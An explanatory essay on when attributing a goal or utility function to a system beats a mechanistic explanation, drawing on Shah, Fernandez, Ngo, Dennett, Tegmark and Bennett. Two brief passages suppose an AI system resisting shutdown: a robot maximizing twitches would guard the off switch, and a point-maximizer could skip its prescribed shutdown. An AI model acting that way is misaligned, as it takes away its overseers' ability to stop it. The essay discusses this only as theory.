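# When a utility function explains behaviour better than a mechanism does

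## Why every behaviour maximizes some utility function

Attributing a goal to a system means explaining its behaviour by what it is trying to bring about. People often explain one another this way, zoologists do it with animals, and engineers do it half seriously with thermostats. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, formalizes this with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that is higher for better outcomes. A system that pursues the corresponding goal picks the actions with the highest expected utility.

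For any behaviour, even a rock's, we can write down a utility function that it maximizes, so saying that a system maximizes one gives no information about the system. One remedy is to attribute a goal to a system only when the goal explains its behaviour better than the best mechanistic explanation does. Building one of these functions by hand shows the problem this comparison has to fix.

A system's history at any moment consists of the inputs it has received and the outputs it has given so far. A policy is a rule that gives the system's output, or the probabilities of its outputs, for every possible history, including histories that never occur. For example, a robot's policy specifies what it would have done if the lights had gone out at three, which a recording of an afternoon when they stayed on would not show.

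Expected utility is an average weighted by probability. If an action leads to an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to an outcome worth 0, its expected utility is 3, and it loses to an action that brings a sure 4. For a whole policy π the sum runs over all the outcomes h that might result:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h)

A policy maximizes U if no other policy has a higher sum.

### A box with a light sensor

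Suppose a box has a light sensor and a motor. At each of two time steps, the sensor reads dark or light, and then the motor either stays still or twitches. We choose the box's policy by tossing coins, so there is no purpose behind it. Under the resulting policy, the box twitches at step 1 if the reading is dark and stays still if it is light. At step 2, it stays still if both readings were dark and twitches otherwise.

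A complete history consists of two readings and two outputs, which makes sixteen histories. For each pair of readings, look up what the policy does, write 1 against that history, and write 0 against the other three:

| Readings | still, still | still, twitch | twitch, still | twitch, twitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark, dark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dark, light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| light, dark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
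| light, light | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the four pairs of readings are equally likely. The box's own policy then has an expected utility of ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, and no policy can do better, because no history has a utility above 1. A box that never moves scores 0. A box that twitches at every step scores ¼, and one that stays still and then twitches, regardless of the light, scores ½. Even a small change to the original policy lowers the score. For example, if the box instead stays still at step 2 after light and then dark, it scores ¾.

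The box's policy is optimal under any beliefs about the light, because it produces a history worth 1 whatever readings arrive. If every pair of readings has a nonzero probability, it is also the only optimal policy, counting two policies as the same when they differ only in what they would do after an output they never give. The box has 64 deterministic policies, and the same method gives each one its own table.

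A function that assigns 1 to what the system does and 0 to everything else is a trivial utility function. Nobody could use it to predict the system's behaviour, because constructing it requires already knowing that behaviour.

### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this recipe to challenge the view of some people in that field that certain theorems of decision theory show a sufficiently capable AI system would pursue goals. The best known of these theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns an agent that compares lotteries, which are gambles with fixed probabilities over outcomes. If the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never run in a circle, and they meet two more technical conditions (continuity and independence), then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. The theorem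 places no limit on what that function may reward.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez summarizes Shah's argument as two premises and a conclusion. The premises are that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. The conclusion is that behaviour that maximizes some utility function is not necessarily goal-directed.

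Shah's example for the second premise is a robot that twitches, whose motors could be wired to a random number generator. A robot that tried to twitch as much as possible would have reason to guard its battery and keep people away from the off switch, but Shah's robot does neither. If it breaks down, it stops, and the matching trivial utility function assigns 1 to a history in which the robot breaks down at exactly that moment.

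The first premise is mathematical. The second rests on ordinary judgement, because Shah doesn't formally define "goal-directed". An opponent could therefore reply that the robot is goal-directed after all, and that so is everything else, including a bottle cap. But that reply would undermine the opponent's own case because, as Grace (2021) points out when reconstructing the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, not all behaviour is dangerous, so a notion of goal-directedness that covers all behaviour cannot be a reason to expect danger.

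Grace nevertheless thinks Shah's argument proves less than readers tend to take from it. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evenings only, a dollar more than the plain membership cost. Some utility function rewards exactly this series of deals. But suppose the program's inner workings favour both saving money and better memberships, and weigh the two differently from one deal to the next. Then the program is wasting money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to change it, even if an outsider can rationalize the purchases. This seems right, and it is compatible with Shah's conclusion, because Grace's argument depends on a fact about the program's inner workings that can't be inferred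 from the statement that its behaviour maximizes some function.

### What the whole policy reveals

One might suspect that we can always find a utility function to fit a behaviour only because our evidence is limited. Many goals are compatible with one afternoon of a robot's twitching, but perhaps an observer who knew what the robot would do under every possible sequence of inputs could rule most of them out. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider an observer who has exactly that knowledge, the system's full policy, and asks whether the policy is optimal for some task.

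A task here is an environment with a success condition. The environment receives the system's outputs and sends back inputs. At each step it also records whether success occurred, but the system cannot see this record. A policy is optimal for the environment if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. The environment represents both the beliefs and the goal that the observer attributes to the system, so it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

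Their theorem is that a policy is deterministic (it leaves nothing to chance) exactly when it is uniquely optimal for some environment. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), and the ideas behind both directions can be stated briefly.

For any deterministic policy, we can construct an environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. The environment checks every output against the policy, and the first wrong output puts it into a condition that the paper calls doom, in which success never occurs. Two requirements keep the optimal policy unique. Every input must remain possible as long as the system follows the policy, because otherwise its response to an impossible input wouldn't affect its chance of success. Success must also never become certain, because after that the system could output anything without reducing its chance of success.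 For a system that runs forever, we can meet both requirements by drawing the inputs at random and giving each correct step a probability of one half of bringing success.

The other direction follows from an averaging argument. A randomized policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the weighted mean of theirs. At least one of those policies must do as well as the mean, so the randomized policy cannot be the only best one. It can still be one of the best. For example, every policy is optimal in an environment where success does not depend on the outputs, so random systems also get trivial attributions.

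Doom also fixes a small defect in Shah's formula, which gives the system 1 point for each step where it does what its policy prescribes. Suppose the policy prescribes switching itself off at noon. A system that maximized the total could skip that step, lose 1 point, and keep collecting points for the rest of the day. Under doom, a single deviation forfeits all later points, so skipping the shutdown no longer raises the total.

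So more data of the same kind does not help. According to the theorem, determinism is the only feature of behaviour shared by all systems that are optimal for some goal, and a rock's behaviour is deterministic too. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to anyone who wants to detect agents by observing them.

The result depends on comparing all policies, including those with memory. Consider a driver who must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether they have passed the first. The driver will fail by always exiting, because that means taking the first exit, and also by never exiting. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best any driver without memory can do. A random policy can therefore be uniquely optimal among policies without memory, and McGregor and colleagues prove a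 result of this kind for their own version of the problem.

### Histories and states

Both Shah's function and the environment with doom reward whole histories, including the system's own outputs. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo distinguishes two ways of inferring preferences from behaviour. One treats outcomes as world-states, which are snapshots of the universe at an instant, and the other treats them as world-trajectories, which are complete courses the universe could take from beginning to end. Ngo later came to doubt that the essay's exact definitions are useful, but stood by its main argument.

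His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. No consistent ranking of the three cities explains why the traveller would spend $150 to end up where they started. A utility function over trajectories can explain it, because the traveller may like going round in circles.

The box shows how much difference the choice makes. Suppose each twitch flips a switch that starts off, and utility depends only on the switch's final position. The box leaves the switch on after two dark readings and off after dark then light, though in each case it could have done the opposite. If either position were worth more than the other, one of these choices would be a mistake. The policy is therefore optimal only if both positions are worth the same, in which case every policy is optimal. Of the 64 deterministic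 policies, only eight maximize a non-constant utility function of the final position, namely the four that always end with the switch on and the four that always end with it off.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a general result of this sort for worlds in which each action leads to one definite next state. When only the final state has value, some policies maximize nothing except a constant function, namely those whose choices conflict, directly or through a chain, over all the final states. This result depends on restricting value to the final state, because if earlier steps can carry arbitrary rewards, every policy is optimal for some utility function. The proof also requires that the system know which state it is in.

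Expected utility maximization is no longer vacuous when one knows the system's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that did not arise, and also narrows the range of the utility function. Shah agreed in discussion that it stops being vacuous given the counterfactual behaviour, but McGregor and colleagues assume all of that behaviour and still get a trivial attribution. Narrowing the range is not enough on its own either, because in any single run the box leaves the switch in one position, and a preference for that position explains the run perfectly. The conflict appears only when two rows of the table are compared.

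Ngo has two objections to defining utility only over states. First, some sensible goals concern trajectories, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single snapshot of the world need contain enough information to show whether the author succeeded. Second, states never strictly recur. The traveller comes home older and with new memories, so being in San Francisco again is a new outcome, and the traveller has not returned to the original state. The same reasoning applies to the box if the final state includes a record of both light readings. No two rows of the table then end in the same state, so the conflict disappears and all 64 policies again maximize a non-constant function.

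Someone therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes count, and as Ngo notes, that decision doesn't follow from any theorem about coherent preferences. There may be good reasons to expect a given system to care about coarse features of the world, such as money or territory, but the argument then depends on those reasons, and the mathematics of utility adds little to it.

Even if the mathematics allows an observer to attribute a goal to any system, one can still ask when doing so is useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied the usual vocabulary for this question by distinguishing three stances for predicting a system. From the physical stance, an observer uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature, which for a chess computer means following currents through circuits. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as its designers intended,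 and predicts the computer's moves from the rules of its program. From the intentional stance, the observer attributes beliefs and goals to the system and expects it to act sensibly on them. The computer wants to win, so it will probably take the undefended queen. McGregor and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a perspective that an observer may or may not adopt. They say their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's account, the idea that for some systems this stance is far more productive than the physical one. Their theorem determines which goals an observer can consistently attribute to a system but provides no way to rank them.

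## How a demand for better explanation excludes trivial utility functions

We can rank the goals we might attribute to a system by comparing explanations that use them with explanations that mention no goals. An intentional explanation derives the system's behaviour from a goal, some beliefs, and the assumption that the system acts well on them. A mechanistic explanation derives the behaviour from inputs, internal states and causal rules. The comparative criterion lets us attribute a goal only if the intentional explanation is better than the mechanistic ones.

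### Dennett's lectern

Dennett came close to this rule in *True Believers* (1981), long before the argument over Shah's robot. He notes that the intentional stance works, at least a little, on a surprising range of things. We can use it to design traps for mammals, and even to predict that a clam will keep its shell shut for as long as it "believes" there is danger. An electrician once used it to explain to Dennett how to protect an underground water pump from lightning. The electrician said that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes settles for second best by mistake, so the trick is to make a better path more obvious to it.

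Dennett then supposes that the lectern in the lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett says that if this makes the lectern an intentional system, then everything is one.

He disqualifies the lectern because the attribution adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. Normally, we first attribute the beliefs that a system ought to have, given what it has been exposed to, and the desires that it ought to have, such as a desire for food or comfort. We then predict what it will do, and the prediction may be wrong. Nothing the lectern does can prove us wrong, because we can always change the belief. If a caretaker wheels it into the corridor and it stays there, we just add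 that it now believes the corridor is the centre of the civilized world.

Unlike the light-sensor box's trivial utility function, which listed whole histories, the lectern's is short and rewards being in a certain place. But "lecterns stay where people put them" yields the same predictions without attributing any beliefs, desires or reasoning to it. So a demand for better explanation excludes some short, natural-looking goals as well as the trivial ones.

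Dennett's official test, however, counts a system as a believer if the intentional strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity. This isn't quite a comparative test, though he adds that the strategy is often the only practical one for people, animals and computers. The electrician's reasoning about lightning led to sensible advice, so it earns some credit if we ask only whether the strategy works. Under the comparative criterion, it would have to do better than an explanation in terms of conductors and electrical resistance, which leads to the same advice and also helps with choosing the wire.

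### Effects and causes

The physicist Max Tegmark builds the comparison into his definition of goal-oriented behaviour, which sive.rs' notes on *Life 3.0* give as "behavior more easily explained via its effect than via its cause". *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) illustrates the idea with the winning shot in a football match. Newton's laws give the simplest explanation of the ball's flight, but saying that the player wants to maximize her team's score is a far simpler explanation of her behaviour than describing atoms pushing one another around.

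His next example is harder. A lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble doesn't head straight for them. She runs further along the beach, where she is faster, and so has less distance to swim. A ray of light also bends when it enters water, and its path also minimizes the travel time. We can predict the bend from a local rule that applies at the surface,

sin θ₁ / v₁ = sin θ₂ / v₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the ray's angles to the perpendicular in air and in water, and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of light in each. Or we can fix the two end points, write down the travel time for every possible crossing point, and look for the minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives the same equation. Tegmark points out that all the laws of classical physics have two such mathematically equivalent forms, one in which the past causes the future and one in which nature optimizes something.

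By Tegmark's own definition, the ray should therefore have no goal, since an explanation that ties is not easier. He concludes instead that goal-oriented behaviour was built into the laws of physics from the start. He finds the optimizing form more elegant, though he concedes that the mathematics is harder. But there is also a reason to break the tie against the ray, because we need to know the destination to use the least-time principle as a goal. The lifeguard's destination is wherever the swimmer is, which we can see before the lifeguard moves. If we point a torch at a pool, we find the ray's destination by looking at where it lands or by calculating it from the local rule. We have then inferred the goal from the behaviour, as we did with the lectern.

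Richer (2021), in *Will AI create a new form of life?*, accuses Tegmark of confusing people's descriptions of a process by its function or end point with an individual's pursuit of a built-in goal, in which it corrects deviations from the path. Richer considers Tegmark's remark that thermodynamics has the "goal" of increasing entropy (roughly, disorder) only a metaphor. The objection has some force against the definition as worded. When we pour cold milk into hot coffee, predicting a uniform lukewarm drink from the end point is much easier than following the molecules, so the coffee seems to count as having a goal.

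The comparative criterion excludes the coffee's utility function for two reasons. First, an intentional explanation has to include beliefs and sensible action on them, and attributing beliefs to the coffee doesn't improve any prediction. Second, an intentional explanation has to be better than the best mechanistic one, which here is that heat flows from the hotter liquid to the colder one until their temperatures are equal. This explanation doesn't require following every molecule, is about as easy to use as one that cites the end point, and mentions only causes.

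### Fernandez's reply to Shah

Ronny Fernandez applied the comparison directly to trivial utility functions. Fernandez thinks Shah's argument is sound but misses a connection. If the *best* way to model a system is as an expected utility maximizer, we do learn something about the system, whether "best" means the least effort for the person predicting or the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour.

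Suppose we want to send someone a program that predicts Shah's twitching robot. We could send a program that prints "twitch" over and over. Or we could send one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible way of twitching, and picks the way that scores highest on the robot's trivial utility function. Fernandez argues that the second program would be longer and would predict the robot no more accurately. The argument against trivial utility functions in general has four steps:

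1. A trivial utility function contains the behaviour that it is meant to explain.
2. We can therefore write the function down only after learning the behaviour from some other source, such as a recording or a description of the mechanism.
3. For this reason the function predicts nothing that we couldn't already predict from that source.
4. To get the behaviour back out of the function, we also need a planner, which searches for the actions with the highest score, and a world model, which works out what each action would lead to. The original source needs neither.

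So every explanation by a trivial utility function has at least one rival with the same predictions and fewer parts. We already have this rival, because we used it to build the function. Fernandez compares such explanations to blaming a mishap on the lady down the street by calling her a witch. The accusation would fit any mishap equally well.

*Grokking the intentional stance* points out, in a discussion of Dennett, that we can require an intentional model to predict behaviour in new kinds of situation as well as to fit what we have already seen. A trivial utility function built only from a recording of the robot's behaviour fails this requirement, because it doesn't predict what the robot will do tomorrow. One built from the robot's full policy does make correct predictions about situations that have never arisen, but we could have read the same predictions directly from the policy.

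A better objection is that the planner could be very simple. A trivial utility function already lists the right output for every history, so the planner could be a few lines of code that look up the entry marked 1. We could then drop the world model, which would make the intentional explanation only a few lines longer than the mechanistic one. But it would still be longer, and because it would get its predictions by looking them up, it would no longer include the beliefs and reasoning that made it intentional.

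### The costs in numbers

The comparison can give different results for two systems, as some invented program lengths show. Suppose a general planner takes 2,000 bits to write down and a suitable world model takes 5,000. The robot repeats a short pattern of twitches until it breaks down at noon. A program that prints the pattern and stops at noon takes 200 bits.

The other system is a chess program that has made 40,000 moves in 1,000 games. We give every explanation the opponents' moves and don't count the bits needed to record them. A typical position has about 32 legal moves, so recording which one the program chose takes 5 bits, or 200,000 bits for all its moves. Now assume that the program wants to win. Dennett remarks that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit. If our planner narrows the choice to eight, and the program always plays one of the eight,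 recording its choice takes only 3 bits per move.

| Explanation | Planner and world model | Pattern, list or goal | Choosing among good moves | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: pattern of twitches | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Robot: trivial utility function | 7,000 | 200 | 0 | 7,200 |
| Chess: list of moves | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Chess: trivial utility function | 7,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 207,000 |
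| Chess: wants to win | 7,000 | 100 | 120,000 | 127,100 |

For both systems, the trivial function is exactly 7,000 bits longer than the recording of behaviour it contains. Making the behaviour more complicated doesn't reduce this difference. If the robot's motors followed 10,000 coin tosses, the recording would take 10,000 bits and the trivial function 17,000.

The goal of winning is different because it doesn't contain the moves. It takes 100 bits to state. Combined with the planner and the rules of chess, it saves 2 bits per move, or 80,000 bits over 40,000 moves, which is many times the number of bits needed to describe the planner and the rules. For the robot, the closest equivalent is the goal of twitching as much as possible, which is also short but doesn't predict the breakdown at noon.

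### From fit to comparison

Before the criterion, the question was whether some utility function fits the behaviour, and the answer was always yes. Now the question is whether the best intentional explanation beats its best rival. If C is the cost of an explanation, counting both its complexity and its errors, we may attribute a goal only if

min C(goal, beliefs and planner) < min C(mechanism)

where each minimum runs over all the explanations of that kind. Trivial utility functions remain among the candidates on the left. But for each of them, the behaviour it contains is a candidate on the right with a lower cost, so a trivial function can never make the inequality true. The result doesn't depend much on how we measure cost. If we count only errors, the two explanations tie, and a tie isn't enough. If we also charge for extra machinery, the trivial function loses.

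Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman drew this conclusion explicitly in their 2021 review of the literature on goal-directedness. They grouped Dennett, Tegmark and Fernandez together, and observed that if we count only the systems that utility maximization explains *best*, it doesn't matter that it can explain every system. The theorem of McGregor and colleagues still holds, but under this criterion it doesn't imply that every deterministic system has a goal.

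Shah didn't see Fernandez's reply as a refutation. He had suggested a similar criterion, under which a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. He also said he had wanted people to base arguments about AI risk on goal-directedness rather than utility maximization, and that Fernandez had done so. He still had doubts about what follows from the criterion, since many people's best model of their own laptop is that it pursues a goal.

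### Restricting goals in advance

The other remedy for triviality is to keep the test of whether a utility function fits, but limit which functions count as goals. Ngo's distinction between states and trajectories suggests one limit, and there are at least three more.

Shah expects that a system which maximizes a utility function explicitly represented inside it will usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. An AI safety writer who goes by Hoagy proposed requiring that, for every function in a class, the system's available actions systematically change its expected utility. The class of all utility functions fails this requirement because it includes constant functions, whose value stays the same whatever the system does. Ngo later suggested defining a system's goals in terms of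 whatever concepts the system itself has, including concepts of its own thoughts or of rules of conduct, instead of using utility functions over world-states.

Requiring a utility function to be explicitly represented has an advantage when a system pursues its goal badly. A chess program might contain an explicit instruction to win, but have a search bug that makes it play almost at random. "Random legal moves" would probably explain its games better than "wants to win", so under the comparative criterion it would have no goal. Someone who looks for an explicitly represented utility function would find one, even before the program has played a game and produced any behaviour to explain.

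The comparative criterion works better for goals that nobody thought to exclude. One of Shah's examples is an agent that always picks actions whose names begin with the letter A. He is sure that this shouldn't count as a goal, but says he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. A utility function that rewards such actions is short and easy to program, so a limit on complexity wouldn't exclude it. But the comparative criterion does, because the rule "choose an action that begins with A" predicts the same behaviour without a planner or a world model.

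A restriction can also exclude too much. If only states of the world can have value, the author in Ngo's example can't have the goal of being read every year for a thousand years. The comparative criterion allows this goal if it explains the author's behaviour better than the alternatives do. A test for explicit representation is also hard to apply to people. Shah thinks many humans are goal-directed even though no goal is built into the brain for them to use in choosing their actions. Ngo's proposal avoids this problem, but it requires us to find a system's concepts first, and it isn't settled what counts as a concept.

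The two remedies are more alike than they look. If we count a longer program against an explanation, a complicated goal starts at a disadvantage. This works like a restriction to simple goals, but without a sharp boundary. Shimi and colleagues noticed that Fernandez's proposal relies on an assumption of this sort, and they considered it an open question how to measure a goal's simplicity.

### What the criterion leaves open

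Shimi and colleagues thought the main weakness of Dennett's approach was its lack of formal detail. They asked whether "better explained" refers to computation, accuracy or both, and how many errors an explanation can have and still be good enough. These choices matter a great deal in the case of the chess program.

Which explanation is better depends partly on the amount of evidence. Describing the program by its goal of winning takes 7,100 bits before the first move and then saves 2 bits per move, so it gives a shorter description than the list only after 3,550 moves, or about ninety games at forty moves each. An observer who has watched only fifty games of the same program should prefer the list.

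Which explanation is better also depends on how explanations are scored. Fernandez notes that one could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but that in most contexts one would do better to ask what one would play in its place to win. That is good advice for someone who has only five minutes, but someone who cares only about getting every move right should use the source code.

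Finally, the result depends on which mechanistic explanation we compare the goal with. A list of moves is a very weak one, so beating it is little evidence for a goal. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. A listener who wants to understand you explains ELIZA's replies much better than a program that prints random sentences, but much worse than the keyword rules. The goal of winning could lose to the chess program's source code in the same way. If the code takes 80,000 bits, it reproduces all 40,000 moves exactly and takes 47,100 fewer bits than the explanation based on winning. But much of that code is a search for winning moves, and if we refuse to count it as a mechanistic explanation for that reason, we can still attribute the goal to the program.

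## Choosing the mechanistic explanation to compare with

The chess program's goal of winning explains its behaviour better than a list of its moves does, but may explain it less well than its source code does. We therefore need a reason for choosing which mechanistic explanation to compare with the goal.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* (1991), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its goals. Chemistry applies to far more of the world than goals do, and in theory it allows more precise explanations. Bennett doesn't accept Descartes's view that physical causes leave a gap in human behaviour that thoughts have to fill. Another possible answer is that we use goals because we often don't know the chemistry, but in that case we should drop them as we learn more.

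Bennett prefers a justification that would still hold if chemistry could explain all behaviour. An animal digs, climbs and swims to get food. There might be a chemical explanation for each of these movements, but they would probably have no chemical feature in common that isn't also found in movements unconnected with food. The goal groups them together and lets us predict that the animal will go after a rabbit, even when we don't yet know how.

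### The unity condition

Bennett turns this into a requirement that he calls the unity condition. A system genuinely has a goal G only if some class of its behaviour meets two requirements:

1. On every occasion in the class, the system acted as it did because it thought this was the way to get G.
2. No single mechanistic generalization covers the whole class.

A mechanistic generalization, for Bennett, is a rule of this form:

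*Whenever the system receives an input of sensory kind S, it makes a movement of motor kind M.*

We define a sensory kind by the intrinsic features of inputs, such as their colour, shape or chemical composition. An evidential kind groups inputs by what they indicate, for example that the animal could get food by doing something. The scent of a rabbit and the sound of it in the grass belong to different sensory kinds but the same evidential kind. We define a motor kind by which muscles move and how, and an instrumental kind by what the movements are likely to achieve. Digging and running belong to different motor kinds, but to the same instrumental kind if both tend to get the rabbit.

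If a sensory-motor rule covers the behaviour, we should use it even when an evidential-instrumental description fits equally well. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives the example of an animal that detects a trace of a chemical in the water, waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. If it does this whenever it detects the chemical, and only then, we can describe the behaviour fully without mentioning food, so we don't need to say that the animal responds to evidence of food by doing something that gets food, though that description also fits.

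Inputs that differ only in the settings of a few parameters count as one kind. For example, one rule can cover turning the head towards a sound from any direction. The kinds also depend on what the animal detects, which may differ from what we notice. We may see nothing in common among a series of situations except that another animal is frightened. But if frightened animals give off a characteristic smell, and the subject detects it each time, its inputs belong to a single sensory kind.

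The definition also has to cover mistakes, such as when an animal digs for food at an empty burrow. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett, 1990) therefore requires only that each situation be significantly similar, given the animal's senses, to situations in which it really could get food. The animal must then move in a way that would be likely to bring food if the situation were one of those.

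### The thermostat, the chameleon and the vending machine

A thermostat seems to have a goal, such as keeping a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing its switch will warm it, and so closes the switch. Bennett replaces this account with the rule that the switch closes whenever the thermostat's temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. We can explain why this rule holds without mentioning beliefs, desires or a goal of 68 degrees. Because one intentional account and one mechanistic account cover the same behaviour, Bennett rejects the intentional one as false, though he thinks philosophers can still learn from it.

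The mechanistic rule predicts the thermostat's behaviour slightly better than the goal does. If we know only that the goal is 68 degrees, we can't tell whether the switch will close at 66 or 67. If somebody holds a lit match next to the thermostat, the rule predicts that the switch will open while the room is still cold. To get that prediction from the goal, we would have to add that the thermostat now falsely believes the room is warm.

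The chameleon is more like something that might have a goal. When it flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, we naturally suppose that it wants to eat the fly and thinks this is how to do it. Bennett expects that if we then discovered a fairly simple mechanism, in which the fly's nearness triggers the tongue and the fly's position sets the direction, thoughtful people would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" He counts that response as evidence for his condition.

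Okasha describes a real case of this kind in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). Portia spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. They seem to scan the terrain before setting out, as if they were planning a route. Experiments showed that the spiders choose their direction at each moment by a rule of thumb, based on whether they see horizontal lines. The rule takes them along the most direct route without any planning.

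Unlike the thermostat, a vending machine doesn't look like a system with a goal once we examine it. The philosopher Ned Block described one that sells a Coke for a dime in state S1 and for a nickel in state S2, and that moves from S1 to S2 when someone inserts a nickel. Block called S2 a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel. Bennett objected that a system that wanted a nickel would do whatever it thought would bring it one, whereas this machine only responds to coins when they arrive and does nothing to get them.

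Bennett also considers whether a vending machine's goal could be to get rid of its bottles. Any coin that worked would then serve the goal, even a foreign coin of the wrong value, so we could never say that the machine had made a mistake. Nor is it sensible to suggest that the machine wants to please its owners. The vending machine therefore has no intentional explanation to compare with the mechanistic one. The thermostat is a useful borderline case because it has an intentional explanation, but the mechanistic one is better. Closing the switch tends to warm the room, which gives the thermostat the bare structure of a goal, but a single rule accounts for everything that structure explains.

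### Why mechanism wins ties

Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, says that when a single goal-based explanation competes with a single mechanistic generalization, we should prefer the mechanistic one because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely. He cites Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) for this. For example, we use temperature to explain kettles, weather and thermostats, but wanting to explain very little outside the animal kingdom. Bennett adds that we should perhaps prefer mechanism even if it takes two or three generalizations to cover what one goal-based explanation covers.

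Bennett later came to doubt a related rule, popular among people who study animal behaviour, that we should always prefer the explanation that credits an animal with less. In *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), he treats this rule only as advice. If two explanations predict different behaviour, we should find out how the animal behaves. Expecting the less generous explanation to be right is sensible on Earth, where most minds happen to be fairly simple, but it could be bad advice on another planet.

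If the explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, Bennett still prefers the less generous one, but this time because it is simpler. Suppose an animal appears to have the concepts of one, two and three, and someone suggests that it also has the concept of four but can use it only to compare groups of four with other groups. This adds both a concept and an obstacle to using it. We might accept the addition if our best theory of how the animal grasps the smaller numbers implied it, and if we knew of similar obstacles in its thinking. Without such support, the extra complexity is unjustified and we should reject the addition.

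This seems a better argument for the tie rule than the one from wider concepts, because it doesn't assume that physical science sets the standard for every explanation. It applies directly to the thermostat, where beliefs and desires would be extra parts that don't improve any prediction. But it supports only half of what Bennett said in 1983. When a goal competes with three separate mechanisms, the goal might be the simpler explanation, and we can't tell without measuring.

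Bennett makes the condition a matter of degree for a similar reason. He rejects a goal that coincides with a single mechanism, welcomes one that draws on thousands, and regards many cases in between as "permissible but not very good". To see why the number of mechanisms matters, suppose an animal recognizes food by twelve kinds of clue and crosses eight kinds of terrain to reach it, moving differently on each. A separate rule for every combination of clue and terrain would take 12 × 8 = 96 rules. The intentional account needs only 21 statements: one for the goal, twelve for what the animal takes as a sign of food, and eight for how it thinks it can cross each kind of terrain.

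| Clues | Terrains | Separate rules | Statements in the intentional account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 | 8 | 96 | 21 |

The goal is a worse explanation than the mechanism in the first row, an equally good one in the second, and a better one by a growing margin after that. The animal doesn't suddenly become a different sort of thing at any particular row. Even so, the thermostat doesn't have a goal even to a small degree, because, as Bennett points out, something can fall below the bottom of a scale.

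### Objections to the condition

In *Racionalne životinje*, a translation of his essay "Rational Animals" (1982), Donald Davidson imagines someone watching a heat-seeking missile. The best explanation the observer can find for its path is that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that moving this way will do so. Davidson says the observer might be justified but would be wrong. His own, better explanation is that the people who designed and built the missile had that desire and belief. He uses the example to answer an argument he associates with Bennett, that we may credit animals with beliefs because doing so works and we have no general, practical alternative.

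Bennett thought Davidson had misunderstood him. Davidson seemed to suggest that, on Bennett's view, a thing could stop having a goal simply because we discovered a mechanism. Bennett replied that it matters whether there is a single mechanism, not whether we know about it, so the chameleon had no goal even before we looked inside it. The two are closer on this point than they seem, because both allow that an observer can reasonably attribute a goal and be mistaken. They disagree about animals, since Davidson thinks only creatures with language have beliefs and desires.

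A drawback of Bennett's reply is that we can only compare a goal with the mechanisms we have thought of, so any attribution of a goal may need correcting if someone finds a new mechanism. The missile also shows that we should sometimes compare the goal with an explanation that cites someone else's goals. For example, we might explain a thermostat's behaviour by its makers' desire to keep the room near 68 degrees.

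Christopher Peacocke (1981), in *Demonstrative thought and psychological explanation*, objected that Bennett's condition would make an intentional explanation spurious for any creature with only one way of catching flies. According to Bennett, this depends on what "one way" means. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he is happy to deny that it has a goal, and he doubts that many people would disagree. But if it makes the same movement in response to a wide variety of clues, it satisfies the condition, because no single sensory kind covers its inputs.

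The objection did change Bennett's view of the output side. Bennett accepts that an animal that always gives the same warning call can still have a goal, provided that very different signs of a predator prompt the call. But it would be magic if the same smell always led an animal to run, climb or dig, whichever would get it food, because the smell would carry no information about which movement to make. So in practice the inputs have to vary.

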